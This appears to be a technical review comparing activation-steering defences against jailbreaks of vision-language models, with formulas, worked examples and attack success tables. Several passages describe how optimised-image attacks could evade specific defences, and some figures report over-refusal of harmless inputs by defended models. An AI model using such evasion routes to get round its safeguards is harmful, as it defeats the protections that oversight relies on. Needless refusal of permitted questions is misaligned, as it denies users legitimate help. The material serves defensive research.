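$$C_m = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_b = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

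SafeSteer applies an ordinary SVD to its steering vectors. The same method applied to the malicious activations would rank (1, 0) first, because they vary most in that direction. But the harmless inputs vary just as much there, so λ = 1. CARE ranks (0, 1) first, because the attacks vary nine times as much as the harmless inputs in that direction. The ratio also becomes very large wherever harmless inputs hardly vary, so CARE gives high ranks to much the same directions as those in NullSteer's null space, but without a sharp cut-off.

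CARE ignores any difference between the benign and malicious means, because Fu and colleagues subtract each group's own mean before computing its covariance. Suppose every malicious activation were a benign one shifted by (0, 20). The two covariances would be identical, both ratios would be 1, and CARE would identify no direction to remove. The difference of means, which ASTRA and most refusal vectors depend on, would give the direction of the shift.

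The directions the method finds could also reflect the kind of attack rather than harm. The malicious set mixes three kinds of attack, and if their activations lie in different places, the directions that separate FigStep from the other attacks will also have a large variance. Computing the directions from one kind of attack at a time would show how much this matters.

### Deleting and fusing

CARE puts the chosen directions into a matrix $U$ and applies

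$$P = I - UU^{\top}, \qquad h' = P h + \beta\,(I-P)\,h_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term removes the part of the FFN output $h$ that lies in the malicious subspace. The second replaces it with the corresponding part of a benign activation, to protect ordinary performance. With $h$ = (10, 8), $h_{\text{benign}}$ = (9, 1) and β = 1, the result in the example is (10, 1).

This works as described only if the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The eigenvalue problem instead scales each column so that $u^{\top}C_b u = 1$. In the example, the benign variance along (0, 1) is 1, so the column has length 1 and the formula works. If the variance were 4, the column would have length ½ and the formula would remove only a quarter of the harmful component. If it were ¼, the column would have length 2 and the formula would reverse the component and triple it. An implementation could avoid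 this by orthonormalising $U$ first, but the printed equations omit that step.

The supplement also includes a guarantee that projection multiplies the squared distance from the benign mean, weighted by $C_m$, by at most $1-\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the smallest ratio kept. But the directions worth removing have $\lambda$ above 1, which would make the bound negative. Since a squared distance can't be negative, the guarantee can't hold in the cases it is meant for.

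CARE runs the image projection and the text projection in parallel and averages the results:

$$h' = w\,h'_{\text{vis}} + (1-w)\,h'_{\text{txt}}, \qquad w = \frac{\|h'_{\text{vis}} - h\|}{\|h'_{\text{vis}} - h\| + \|h'_{\text{txt}} - h\|}$$

This version comes from the proof in the supplement. The main text has $h_{\text{txt}}$ in place of $h$ in the numerator, which is probably a misprint. The projection that changes the activation more gets more weight.

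Averaging removes only part of each harmful component. For example, suppose there is no benign term, the two subspaces are perpendicular, and the harmful component has length 3 in the image subspace and length 1 in the text subspace. Then $w$ = 0.75, and the average removes 75% of the image component and 25% of the text component, leaving each with length 0.75. If the two had equal lengths, half of each would remain. Applying one projection after the other would remove both completely.

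### How far CARE adapts to the input

The correction depends on the input in two ways. An activation with a larger component in the malicious subspaces has more removed, and the balance between image and text changes with each prompt. But CARE has no gate, so it makes the same replacement for harmless inputs as for attacks. Harmless inputs are preserved only to the extent that they resemble $h_{\text{benign}}$ along the deleted directions.

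The defense has a moderate effect on ordinary use. On 100 MM-Vet questions, scores fell by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA-OneVision. Refusals of harmless but risky-sounding questions in OR-Bench rose from 15.1% to 21.9%, and the defended model refused 2.5% of MM-Vet questions, while the undefended model refused none. When Fu and colleagues added 500 Flickr photographs to the benign set, the MM-Vet score rose from 61.4 to 63.8, presumably because more varied benign data gives a better estimate of the directions required for ordinary inputs.

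### Attack results

The table gives ASR in percent. The figures for optimised images are averages over the four attack strengths also used to test ASTRA.

| Attack | LLaVA-OneVision, none | LLaVA-OneVision, CARE | Qwen2.5-VL, none | Qwen2.5-VL, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 45.7 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 6.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 36.5 | 9.1 | 36.3 | 8.7 |
| PGD, toxicity | 60.2 | 12.9 | 59.2 | 6.7 |
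| PGD, jailbreak | 64.8 | 12.7 | 72.2 | 8.2 |
| Auto-PGD, toxicity | 62.7 | 7.4 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Auto-PGD, jailbreak | 68.1 | 8.4 | 66.9 | 7.4 |
| MI-FGSM, toxicity | 82.3 | 10.4 | 78.0 | 11.3 |
| MI-FGSM, jailbreak | 85.3 | 10.3 | 81.7 | 12.9 |

CARE stops most attacks of every kind in the table, both structured and optimised. In the main comparison, which covers the table's first four rows, it had the lowest ASR among six defences, including ASTRA and SPO-VLM, in 17 of 20 tests.

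Some of the reported results conflict. The undefended LLaVA-OneVision has an ASR of 22.0% on JailBreakV in the component tests, less than half its rate in the main results. For jailbreak images at ε = 64/255 on the same model, CARE's ASR is reported as both 8.5% and 15.1%, and at the higher figure CARE would no longer beat the next best defence in that test. These conflicts make the ranking of the defences unclear, though the large reductions in ASR are still clear.

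Fu and colleagues present the PGD results as transfer to unseen attacks, which is true only in the narrow sense that the test images are new. The malicious training set already contained adversarial samples, and the PGD attacks start from photographs in COCO, which also supplied the benign examples. JailBreakV also supplied training images, though the team excluded those from the test. MM-SafetyBench differs most from the training data, but even its pictures of written phrases resemble FigStep's.

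They report no adaptive attack. They call Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM stronger than PGD, but don't say that either was aimed at the defended model. On LLaVA-OneVision, Auto-PGD did better than PGD without a defence but worse than PGD with CARE in place, as one would expect if the attacker had ignored CARE. A fixed projection doesn't block gradients, so an attacker who knew about the defence could easily run PGD through it and search for harmful answers that don't depend on the deleted directions.

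### What each subspace contributes

For the component tests, Fu and colleagues removed one subspace at a time. These are the ASRs for Qwen2.5-VL, in percent.

| Subspaces used | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Toxicity images, 64/255 | Jailbreak images, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 36.3 | 61.1 | 73.2 |
| Random | 22.3 | 36.1 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| Text only | 10.7 | 26.7 | 46.1 | 30.2 |
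| Image only | 14.3 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 27.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 10.7 |

Using the text and image subspaces together works better than using either alone on every attack. The text subspace helps more against JailBreakV, which consists mostly of text jailbreaks with an image attached, and the image subspace helps far more against toxicity images. The two are about equally useful against jailbreak images, so an attack that arrives through the image also affects the text tokens.

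The random control is weak in the same way as ASTRA's, because 256 random directions out of about 4,000 account for only about 6% of a typical activation's squared length.

### Removing the effect of the image itself

CARE needs examples of successful attacks. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, use none. Their method, TBOP, starts from the observation that merely attaching an image makes a VLM less likely to refuse, even if the image is blank. For each of a set of text questions, they measure the shift that a blank image causes in the last layer's activation at the last input token:

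$$d_i = h(\text{text}_i, \text{blank}) - h(\text{text}_i)$$

An SVD of these shifts gives 32 main directions, the columns of $V$, and TBOP removes them from every input:

$$h' = (I - VV^{\top})\,h$$

Suppose a question alone produces the activation (2, 5) and the same question with a blank image produces (6, 5). The shift is (4, 0), and TBOP deletes its direction, which maps both activations to (0, 5). Subtracting the shift would have restored (2, 5), but the right amount to subtract differs between inputs. TBOP doesn't have to estimate that amount, but it also deletes whatever else the model represents along that direction.

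Han and colleagues argue that the shift harms ordinary answers too. The main shift directions for harmful and ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. When the team pushed activations further along these directions, the model gave instructions for harmful requests and, at the largest shifts, answered "No" to every yes-or-no question about a picture.

On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, TBOP cut ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 38.9% to 5.1% and raised the MM-Vet score from 41.9 to 44.0. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 57.2% to 63.1%. Safety methods don't usually improve ordinary performance, and the gains also appeared on the 13-billion-parameter version.

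The safety results depend heavily on which questions are used to compute the shifts. Han and colleagues took these questions from MM-SafetyBench and from MME, a benchmark of ordinary yes-or-no questions, and excluded them from the tests. ASR was 36.5% with MME questions alone and 7.1% with MM-SafetyBench questions alone, against 38.6% without a defence. If the harm came only from the presence of an image, ordinary questions should have revealed the same directions. The harmful questions evidently add something, perhaps the change from refusing to complying that the blank image itself causes. TBOP also benefits from a rule that ends its answer as soon as it produces a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which cuts off any harmful text that might follow.

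TBOP is the only one of these three designs that its developers tested with images optimised on the defended model, and it barely helped. At ε = 64/255, the average toxicity score on the 7-billion-parameter model was 78.1% with TBOP and 82.3% without it. On the larger model, the difference was less than one percentage point. An optimised image can jailbreak the model without the shift that a blank image causes.

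### Strengthening the warning signs

*Risk Awareness Injection* (RAI; Wang, Chen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) takes the opposite approach by making dangerous content in the image more conspicuous, so that the model's own refusal training takes effect.

RAI takes the model's vectors for nine words or labels, such as "violence", "fraud" and "weapons". At the first layer, it compares each visual token $h_v$ with each word vector $u_k$. Where the cosine exceeds a threshold τ, it adds some of the word:

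$$h_v' = h_v + \sum_{k:\, s_{v,k} > \tau} s_{v,k}\,\frac{u_k}{\|u_k\|}, \qquad s_{v,k} = \cos(h_v, u_k)$$

If a visual token's cosine similarity with "fraud" is 0.08 and this exceeds the threshold, RAI adds a vector of length 0.08 in the direction of "fraud". It does this once per input and doesn't change the text tokens. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough, and changing more worsened the model's perception. Because RAI gates each visual token, it has the best means of the three designs for leaving harmless inputs unchanged.

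RAI may push less strongly against the jailbreaks that succeed. Its push is proportional to the similarity between the visual tokens and the danger words, and Wang, Chen and colleagues found that this similarity was lower in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones. The difference is small at the first layer, which limits the problem.

RAI's most credible results are for Qwen2-VL. Its average ASR on six MM-SafetyBench scenarios fell from 49.4% to 4.7%, and the six rates behind the lower average each correspond to a whole number of questions, as measured rates should. Other parts of the evaluation are unreliable. On this benchmark, each of the four rival defences has an ASR that is the same fraction of the undefended rate in every scenario (0.90, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.30), and RAI's own rates on DeepSeek-VL are all about 0.153 times the undefended rate. Separate experiments would not give such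 uniform ratios, so these figures can't be direct measurements and can't be used to rank the methods.

The judging also favours RAI. An answer counts as safe if it contains any word on a list that includes "illegal", "harmful" and even "However". RAI adds the idea of illegality to the image, which probably makes the model more likely to write "illegal", whether or not it then complies. Every model also had a system prompt that listed the unsafe categories and demanded refusal, and RAI was not tested without it.

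RAI lowered scores on MM-Vet, which tests ordinary tasks, by at most 0.4 points. Wang, Chen and colleagues didn't test harmless questions about dangerous-looking pictures, such as a sword in a museum, where an injected "weapons" signal could cause a needless refusal. They also didn't test optimised images. Because the word vectors are part of the model, an attacker with the weights can compute every cosine and adjust the pixels until none exceeds the threshold.

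## Separating harm from the effect of having an image (2024 to 2026)

Most of the gates described so far project an activation onto a direction and treat a large value as a sign of harm. Adding any image, even a blank one, shifts the activations and can therefore change that value. TBOP removes the main directions of this shift. Other methods try to determine how much of the shift concerns safety.

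### The shift an image causes

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 harmful text questions, each paired with a harmless photograph. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of them. That share was 56.9% with a blank image and 1.9% with no image. When the team plotted the last-layer activations in two dimensions, inputs with an image were separate from text-only inputs. They concluded that an image moves activations out of the region where the language model's safety training works.

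Their method, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), estimates this movement and reverses it. For a text $x$ with image $I$, it uses a meaningless image $I_0$ to measure the effect of having an image:

$$h' = h(x, I) + \alpha\,\big[h(x) - h(x, I_0)\big]$$

The term in brackets points from the activation with the meaningless image to the text-only activation. One version of CMRM computes this term separately for each input, which takes extra passes through the model, while the other uses a single vector for all inputs.

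With α = 1, the per-input version cut unsafe answers on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the single vector cut them to 5.4%. On 330 text jailbreaks paired with related photographs, the rate fell from 21.5% to 4.5% with the per-input version and 8.3% with the single vector. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about 2 points. The correction had to cover nearly the whole language model. In one test, applying the single vector to all 32 layers left 4.3% of answers unsafe, while applying it only to layers 5 to 24 left 16.9% unsafe.

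The method as written has two faults. First, its last formula subtracts the bracketed term, which would push activations further from the text region, so the code presumably adds it. Second, the single vector is the first principal component of the bracketed differences. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so the vector leaves out any shift that all inputs share, as CARE's covariance matrices do. The per-input version doesn't have this second problem, and it gave better results on most of the tests.

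In these tests the harm was always in the text, so removing the image's influence was enough to restore a refusal. That doesn't help against FigStep, where the text alone is harmless and the model has no refusal to restore.

### How much of the shift concerns safety

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared each image input with the same request with a written caption in place of the image. Linear classifiers trained to separate safe from unsafe text inputs were about 90% accurate in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When given images instead of captions, the same classifiers labelled about 95% of the safe inputs "safe", but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

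The error was larger when an attack succeeded. Let $s$ be the average activation for safe text minus the average for unsafe text. The shift caused by the image had a cosine with $s$ above 0.7 for harmful requests that succeeded and below 0.2 for those that failed. Blank images also moved activations toward the safe side.

Their defence, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along $s$:

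$$h' = h_{\text{img}} - \frac{(h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}})^{\top}s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Suppose $s$ = (0, −1), so that a lower second entry looks safer. The activation is (2, 5) with a caption and (6, 3) with the image, a shift of (4, −2). The part of this shift along $s$ is (0, −2). ShiftDC removes that part from the image activation, which gives (6, 5) and keeps the visual content in the first entry.

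Multiplying the formula by $s$ gives $h'^{\top}s = h_{\text{cap}}^{\top}s$, so the steered activation's component along the safety direction comes entirely from the caption. If the caption leaves out the dangerous object, ShiftDC cannot correct for it. As with RAS, an attacker could try to optimise an image so that the model describes it as harmless.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut ASR from 62.4% to 8.5% on FigStep and from 78.3% to 7.2% on the illegal-activity questions of MM-SafetyBench, shown as a picture with a written phrase. The MM-Vet score hardly changed. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful and did not test optimised images.

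In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) measured how images shift activations in five models, at three layers each. Harmless images and jailbreak images moved activations in similar directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 between the two average shifts, so the direction mostly reflects the presence of an image. On the LLaVA-1.5 layer they examined most closely, jailbreak images moved activations further than harmless ones did.

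They also tested whether the shift causes models to comply. They took jailbreaks that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused when the image was missing, and subtracted the average harmless-image shift at layer 16. The refusal rate rose from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left the rate at 15.9%, so disruption alone doesn't explain the increase.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how one counts refusals. Yin and colleagues first looked for refusal phrases at the start of the answer, and the average gain over the 15 settings was 41 points. The average gain was only 8 points with a language-model judge that also recognised indirect refusals. This judge counted at least 81% of the answers as refusals even without steering.

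The shift also overlapped with a refusal direction computed from text alone. Their cosine averaged 0.35, so the text direction accounts for only about 12% of the shift's squared length. The audit calls the text direction "CMRM-like", but CMRM's own vector measures the effect of an image, so the comparison doesn't test CMRM. The definition also leaves the text direction's sign unclear. Subtracting the direction increased refusals on average, so it probably points from refusal toward compliance, which would fit Zou and colleagues' finding that images make requests look safer.

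### Raw projections in MARS

A defender who wants to use a text refusal direction on images has to deal with this shift. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, June 2026) presents a method for doing so called MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering). MARS starts with 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions. It subtracts the average activation $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ for the harmless instructions that the model answered from the average $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the harmful ones that it refused, then scales the difference to a unit vector $\hat d$. The method's main practical advantage is that it uses no unsafe images, which are harder to collect than unsafe text.

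The team first tried multiplying the component that an activation already has along this direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h^{\top}\hat d)\,\hat d$$

When models were asked to caption safe and unsafe images, steering with the text direction made them refuse more of the unsafe images than of the safe ones in most layers, so the direction carried over to some extent. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3, it also made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. Both kinds of image had large projections onto the refusal direction, and the average cosine for unsafe images was barely higher than for safe ones.

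This seems to contradict the finding that images move activations toward the safe side, but the two teams used different models and measured different things. Suppose that, along the refusal direction, text requests average 10 when the model accepts them and 14 when it refuses them, while harmless images lie at 8 and harmful ones at 9. Every image would then have a large positive projection, measured from zero, but would still be on the accepting side of the text requests. Gemma 3's behaviour fits this example. Without steering, it refused only 0.1% of the safe images, so their large projections can't have meant that it was about to refuse.

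MARS therefore subtracts the average activation $\mu_{\text{neu}}$ for randomly coloured images, which have the effect of an image but no content:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}$$

In the example, subtracting a neutral average of 8.5 would turn the two values into −0.5 and 0.5. D'Incà and colleagues found that this step clearly increased the separation between safe and unsafe images in all three models they examined. ASTRA centres its activations for a similar reason but uses ordinary photographs. MARS needs very few images for its average. D'Incà and colleagues used 128, and using only eight reduced refusals of unsafe images by at most 4.4 points on any of the five models they later tested.

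### A gate that is nearly on or off

MARS steers only if the centred activation has a positive projection onto the refusal direction:

$$s = \max(h_c^{\top}\hat d,\, 0)\,\hat d$$

It then scales $s$ by the distance $r$ from the activation to the nearer of the two text averages, which the team calls centroids:

$$r = \min\big(\|h_c - \mu_{\text{acc}}\|,\ \|h_c - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|\big), \qquad h' = h + \frac{r}{\|s\| + \epsilon}\,s$$

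The centroids are also centred, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as adaptive steering within a trust region, a sphere around the activation that just reaches the nearer centroid.

The scaling cancels most of the adaptation. Write $p$ for a positive projection, so that $s = p\,\hat d$ and $\|s\| = p$. The shift is

$$\frac{r}{p + \epsilon}\,p\,\hat d \approx r\,\hat d$$

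The step no longer depends on the size of $p$. Any positive projection well above ε triggers a full step of length $r$, and any negative one triggers no step. In the table, the refusal direction is (0, 1), and the centroids are at (0, −2) for accepted requests and (0, 2) for refused ones.

| Centred activation | Projection | Distance $r$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −0.1) | −0.1 | 3.55 | (0, 0) |
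| (3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 3.55 | (0, 3.55) |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 3.00 | (0, 3.00) |

The first two inputs are almost identical, but MARS steers only one of them, and it pushes that one further than the third input, which is already level with the refusal centroid. The distance $r$ includes every difference between an activation and the text averages, and most of those differences have nothing to do with harm. An unusual but harmless picture could therefore have a large $r$, and MARS would apply the whole push even if the picture's projection were only slightly above zero.

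The step also doesn't go toward the centroid that sets its length. In the second row, the activation ends at (3, 3.65), which is well past the refusal centroid in the second entry and still 3.4 units away from it. Staying within the sphere therefore doesn't guarantee that the steered activation resembles one the model normally produces.

The remaining choice is which layer to steer. MARS scores each layer on whether a second set of text prompts gives a similar refusal direction, how accurately the centroids classify those prompts, and how far the harmless ones lie on the accepting side. It then steers one layer, between 22 and 26 in the five models tested, at every input token and at the first token of the answer. When all layers were steered instead, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused less than 1% of unsafe images, and InternVL3.5's score on MMMU-Pro, a hard exam with pictures, fell by half.

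### Results on images and video

The next table gives refusal rates in percent without and with MARS, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on MMMU-Pro. The first two columns are for captioning. Video-SafetyBench pairs harmless-sounding text with harmful videos, as HADES and MM-SafetyBench do here with images.

| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Video | MMMU-Pro |
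|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 17.9 → 59.2 | 23.7 → 32.5 | – | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 17.2 → 95.8 | 39.8 → 81.3 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 26.3 → 55.9 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 46.3 → 85.3 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 39.3 → 39.3 |
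| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 45.2 → 76.9 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 35.6 → 24.5 |

MARS increased refusals of harmful inputs in every test. Most surprisingly, it tripled Qwen3-VL's refusals of the 2,264 video attacks, although the refusal direction came from text and the method used no video data. LLaVA-1.5 had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions, so its refusal direction was based on just 33 examples, but MARS still raised its refusals by 32 points on HADES and 28 points on unsafe images.

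A refusal phrase doesn't always make an answer safe. On HADES, D'Incà and colleagues also had a safety classifier judge the answers. For InternVL3.5 with MARS, 88.3% of answers contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier rated only 79.8% safe. So at least 8.5% of the answers contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe, though the classifier could not see the images and may have misjudged them.

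The effect on ordinary use varies sharply between models. Four models' MMMU-Pro scores changed by no more than a tenth of a point, which suggests that the gate stayed shut for nearly all exam questions. Qwen3.5 lost 11 points, almost a third of its score, which the team understates as modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6% of the safe images, so a test on photographs does not show how a model will handle exam questions. An on/off gate makes such a loss more likely, because a small error in the centre can open it fully for a whole class of inputs. With AdaSteer, a steering method for text models, Qwen3.5 refused slightly more of MM-SafetyBench (80.0%) and scored 41.0% on MMMU-Pro.

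Removing centring from MARS raised the refusal rate for safe images from 7.3% to 99.2% on Molmo2 and from 10.3% to 63.9% on InternVL3.5. On Qwen3-VL, it raised the rate for safe images from 2.2% to 14.8%, but it also raised the rate for unsafe images from 78.5% to 97.9%. Subtracting the neutral average evidently moves some harmful images below zero as well as safe ones.

The one-sided gate mattered less. Without it, when an input's projection is negative, MARS pushes the input toward acceptance by the full distance $r$. Removing the gate barely changed refusal rates but lowered MMMU-Pro scores by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

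### Do text directions transfer to images?

ASTRA derives its vectors from images because text-derived vectors gave uneven protection against optimised images, whereas MARS works with a direction derived from text alone. These results are compatible because the tests differed. The most important difference is that MARS was tested on harmful pictures and legible text, but not on images with optimised pixels. ASTRA's comparison also apparently added the text vectors at a fixed strength, while MARS centres the activations, uses a gate and chooses the layer for each model. The two were also tested on different models.

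The captioning test is good evidence that a text direction can respond to what an image shows. Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of unsafe images and 2.2% of safe ones, and since every request was harmless, the difference must come from the images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) argues that steering the language model at late text positions can outweigh visual evidence and fails when the decision to refuse should depend on the image. It derives its vectors from contrasting images instead. MARS's result counts against the strong form of that argument, though the loss on Qwen3.5 shows that steering the language model can still damage performance on visual tasks.

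Optimised images could be much harder for MARS to stop. Arditi and colleagues' adversarial suffix lowered the projection onto the refusal direction, and if an optimised image does the same, MARS's gate will not open. An attacker who knows the defence could optimise for this directly, and would only need to bring the projection just below zero to avoid the entire push. Testing MARS on the ASTRA team's optimised images, first unchanged and then optimised to close the gate, would show how far the text direction transfers.

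*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) gives a reason why a direction derived from text might be useful for images that haven't been optimised. The researchers studied requests that become harmful only when seen with the image, and they call the resulting loss of safety cross-modal safety drift. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests with the harm in the text but to only 53.3% with the harm in the image.

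The team read 200 of the model's failures. In 37%, the answer ignored the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model identified that part but still didn't treat the request as risky. For instance, when asked about swapping parts of "this mechanical item", it identified a firearm and then gave advice. Better image recognition alone would not prevent this second kind of failure.

Xiao and colleagues then took the average activation for harmful text requests that the model had refused and subtracted the average for risky image requests that it had answered. Adding this difference to the activations for the risky image requests made the model more likely to refuse them. At many layers, it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions about pictures. But around layer 16 of Qwen3-VL, before the layers that most directly produce refusals, it affected the risky requests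 much more than the harmless ones.

Their method, SRT (safety-awareness representation transfer), starts from such a vector and trains it to keep its effect on risky requests while changing the model's output on harmless ones as little as possible. SRT adds the same vector to every input, without a gate, so any selectivity has to come from how later layers respond to it. Because the training uses risky images, SRT is weaker evidence than MARS that text data alone is enough.

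On Qwen3-VL-8B, SRT cut ASR from 28.6% to 8.2% on FigStep and from 43.1% to 23.1% on MM-SafetyBench. On SIUO, where the text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together, unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't simply refusing everything. On a harder set that pairs harmless text with unsafe images, ASR was still 64.5%, down from 92.5%. The MM-Vet score rose slightly, but SRT's training data included all of the MM-Vet questions, so the score is weak evidence of how SRT affects other harmless inputs.

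ShiftDC did worse in the same tests than in its developers' own. It lowered FigStep's ASR on Qwen3-VL from 28.6% to 22.8% but raised it on LLaVA-OneVision from 42.8% to 54.2%. On another set of requests, which combine text and an image that are each harmless alone, it raised Qwen3-VL's ASR from 56.7% to 86.5%. A caption can't supply a warning when neither part is dangerous alone, which would explain why ShiftDC doesn't help on these requests, but not why it raises the ASR.

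### Separating inputs without controlling the answer

Even when a projection measures harm, pushing activations along the same direction may not change the model's behavior. Suppose activations average (1, 10) for harmful inputs and (−1, −10) for harmless ones, and refusal depends only on the first entry. The difference-of-means direction separates the two groups easily, but it points almost entirely along the second entry, so a push of length 5 changes the first entry by only about 0.5. Steering along this direction would therefore have little effect on refusal, even though a classifier could use it very well.

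Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (October 2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar result inside an image encoder. At several layers of Qwen3-VL-4B's encoder, they subtracted the average activation for safe images from that for unsafe ones. They then scaled each visual token's component along the resulting direction, much as in MARS's first attempt. Safe and unsafe images were clearly separated at layer 20, but steering layers 18 to 20 left the refusal rate for unsafe images between 80% and 84%, compared with 84% without steering. The strongest setting also raised refusals of safe images from 32% to 66%.

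Layers 7 to 10 responded much more. The table shows the results of steering all visual tokens in these layers. A strength of α multiplies the component by 1 + α, so a strength of −4 reverses the component and triples its length.

| Strength α | Unsafe images refused, % | Safe images refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96 | 88 |
| −2 | 82 | 30 |
| 0 | 84 | 32 |
| 1 | 94 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 44 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

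Karamat and colleagues call this strong control in both directions. The layers clearly affect refusal, but refusals don't change steadily with α. They rise at α = 1, fall at 4 and rise again at −4. Refusals of safe images also rise and fall with those of unsafe ones. Some of the effect may come from damaging the model's representation of the image. Shrinking all activations in these layers by 15% made the model refuse every ordinary captioned photograph it was shown, where it had refused none before. Steering equally strongly in a random direction would help distinguish damage from control, but the study doesn't include this test. The steering also uses raw projections, so it multiplies whatever all images have in common along with any sign of harm.

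Steering in the language model can still work, since MARS steers there and its higher refusal rates are direct evidence of control. But MARS chooses its layer by how well text prompts separate there, and good separation doesn't guarantee that steering at that layer will change the model's behaviour. This may explain its weakest result, on InternVL3.5, where it refused only 11.9% of the video attacks. SASA, a defence that trains a classifier on activations and replaces flagged answers with a fixed refusal, refused 76.9%. SASA had jailbreak examples to train on, and it needs the activations only to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Either MARS's gate stayed shut or its steering had too little effect, and counting how often the gate opened on those videos would show which.

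## Tests by other groups and the strength of the evidence (2025 to 2026)

Most of the success rates so far come from the defences' own designers. Other groups have since tested several of these defences, most often ASTRA. They generally found that ASTRA stops most image attacks, but in one test it had almost no effect on MiniGPT-4. Nearly all of these groups were presenting a rival method, and some of their tests were small.

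### ASTRA in rivals' tests

Zeng and colleagues ran ASTRA on the same 40 questions and eight kinds of input as SafeSteer. The table gives the number of attempts out of 40 that GPT-4o judged successful, first without a defence and then with ASTRA.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 18 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| FigStep | 39 → 2 | 21 → 20 | 12 → 4 |
| Query-relevant | 37 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 10 → 6 |
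| SI-Attack | 13 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 7 → 13 |
| VAJM | 20 → 1 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
| BAP | 16 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| UMK | 35 → 0 | 39 → 37 | 40 → 0 |
| HADES | 23 → 12 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| All 320 attempts | 201 → 31 | 76 → 72 | 78 → 29 |

ASTRA cut average ASR from 62.8% to 9.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.4% to 9.1% on Qwen2.5-VL. On MiniGPT-4 it went only from 23.8% to 22.5%. (The paper prints 25.6% for the undefended MiniGPT-4, but its eight separate rates average 23.8%.)

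ASTRA stopped every UMK attack on the other two models but only 2 of 39 on MiniGPT-4. The fault is more likely in the direction, the layer or the centre than in an α set too low. MiniGPT-4's MM-Vet score fell from 23.3 to 19.7, so the steering was evidently strong enough to change ordinary answers.

Zeng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, while ASTRA's developers had used a 13-billion-parameter version, so the original settings would not carry over. A better choice of layer might have made the defence work. Even so, defenders can't assume that ASTRA will work when they set it up on a new model. In a second test, with 450 structured attacks from other harm scenarios, ASR again fell much more on LLaVA-1.5 (from 57.3% to 13.3%) than on MiniGPT-4 (from 22.9% to 20.0%).

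Fu and colleagues tested ASTRA as a baseline for CARE and got more consistent results. On LLaVA-OneVision, ASTRA cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 12.0% on JailBreakV and from 36.5% to 15.4% on MM-SafetyBench. The JailBreakV reduction is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting rates for the undefended model. On Qwen2.5-VL, ASTRA cut the rate from 20.0% to 12.3% on JailBreakV and from 36.3% to 15.6% on MM-SafetyBench.

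ASTRA cut the average success rate of jailbreak images made with PGD, across four attack strengths, from 64.8% to 17.7% on LLaVA-OneVision and from 72.2% to 11.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. In Fu and colleagues' supplement, images made with MI-FGSM, a related optimiser, succeeded more often against ASTRA, averaging 21.7% and 19.4% on the two models respectively.

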